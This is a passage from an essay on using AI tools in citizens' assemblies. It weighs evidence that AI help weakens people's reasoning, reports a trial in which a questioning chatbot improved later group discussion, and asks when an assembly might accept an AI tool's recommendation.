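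Chwalisz and colleagues say in one place that this evidence is not yet fully established, but in another that handing thinking over to AI "atrophies our reasoning skills". The more cautious statement is right. A drop after ten minutes can hardly be atrophy. People who had AI help may have had less practice at the task than those who worked unaided, or been less willing to persist once the help stopped. Reporting less effort is also different from becoming less able. None of this research followed members of an assembly, and Chwalisz and colleagues call for ways to measure whether people's deliberative capacities grow or shrink.

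The trial by Li and colleagues comes closer to applying Krakauer's test to deliberation. Users no longer had the chatbot when they talked with one another, but their discussions still scored better than other people's. By this measure, which has the weaknesses described earlier, a questioning chatbot complemented people's abilities for at least the next ten minutes. It would take months to find out whether the effect lasts or whether people come to need the chatbot before every discussion.

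The argument from skill is also limited by scale, because organisers have held just over a thousand assemblies and similar forums worldwide, and hardly anyone has trained in one. If AI does weaken people's reasoning, most of the damage will probably happen at school and at work, whatever software an assembly uses. For this reason, Chwalisz and colleagues want many more assemblies, and want citizens to learn to run them. They also observe that a human facilitator who does all the work can leave a group as dependent as software can.

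One case remains open, in which a tool produces a better recommendation than the members could have and the members understand why it is better. It seems reasonable for an assembly to accept such help with working out how high a flood wall must be. The assembly has less reason to accept help with deciding which neighbourhood to protect first, because its members will have to defend that choice to residents of the others.
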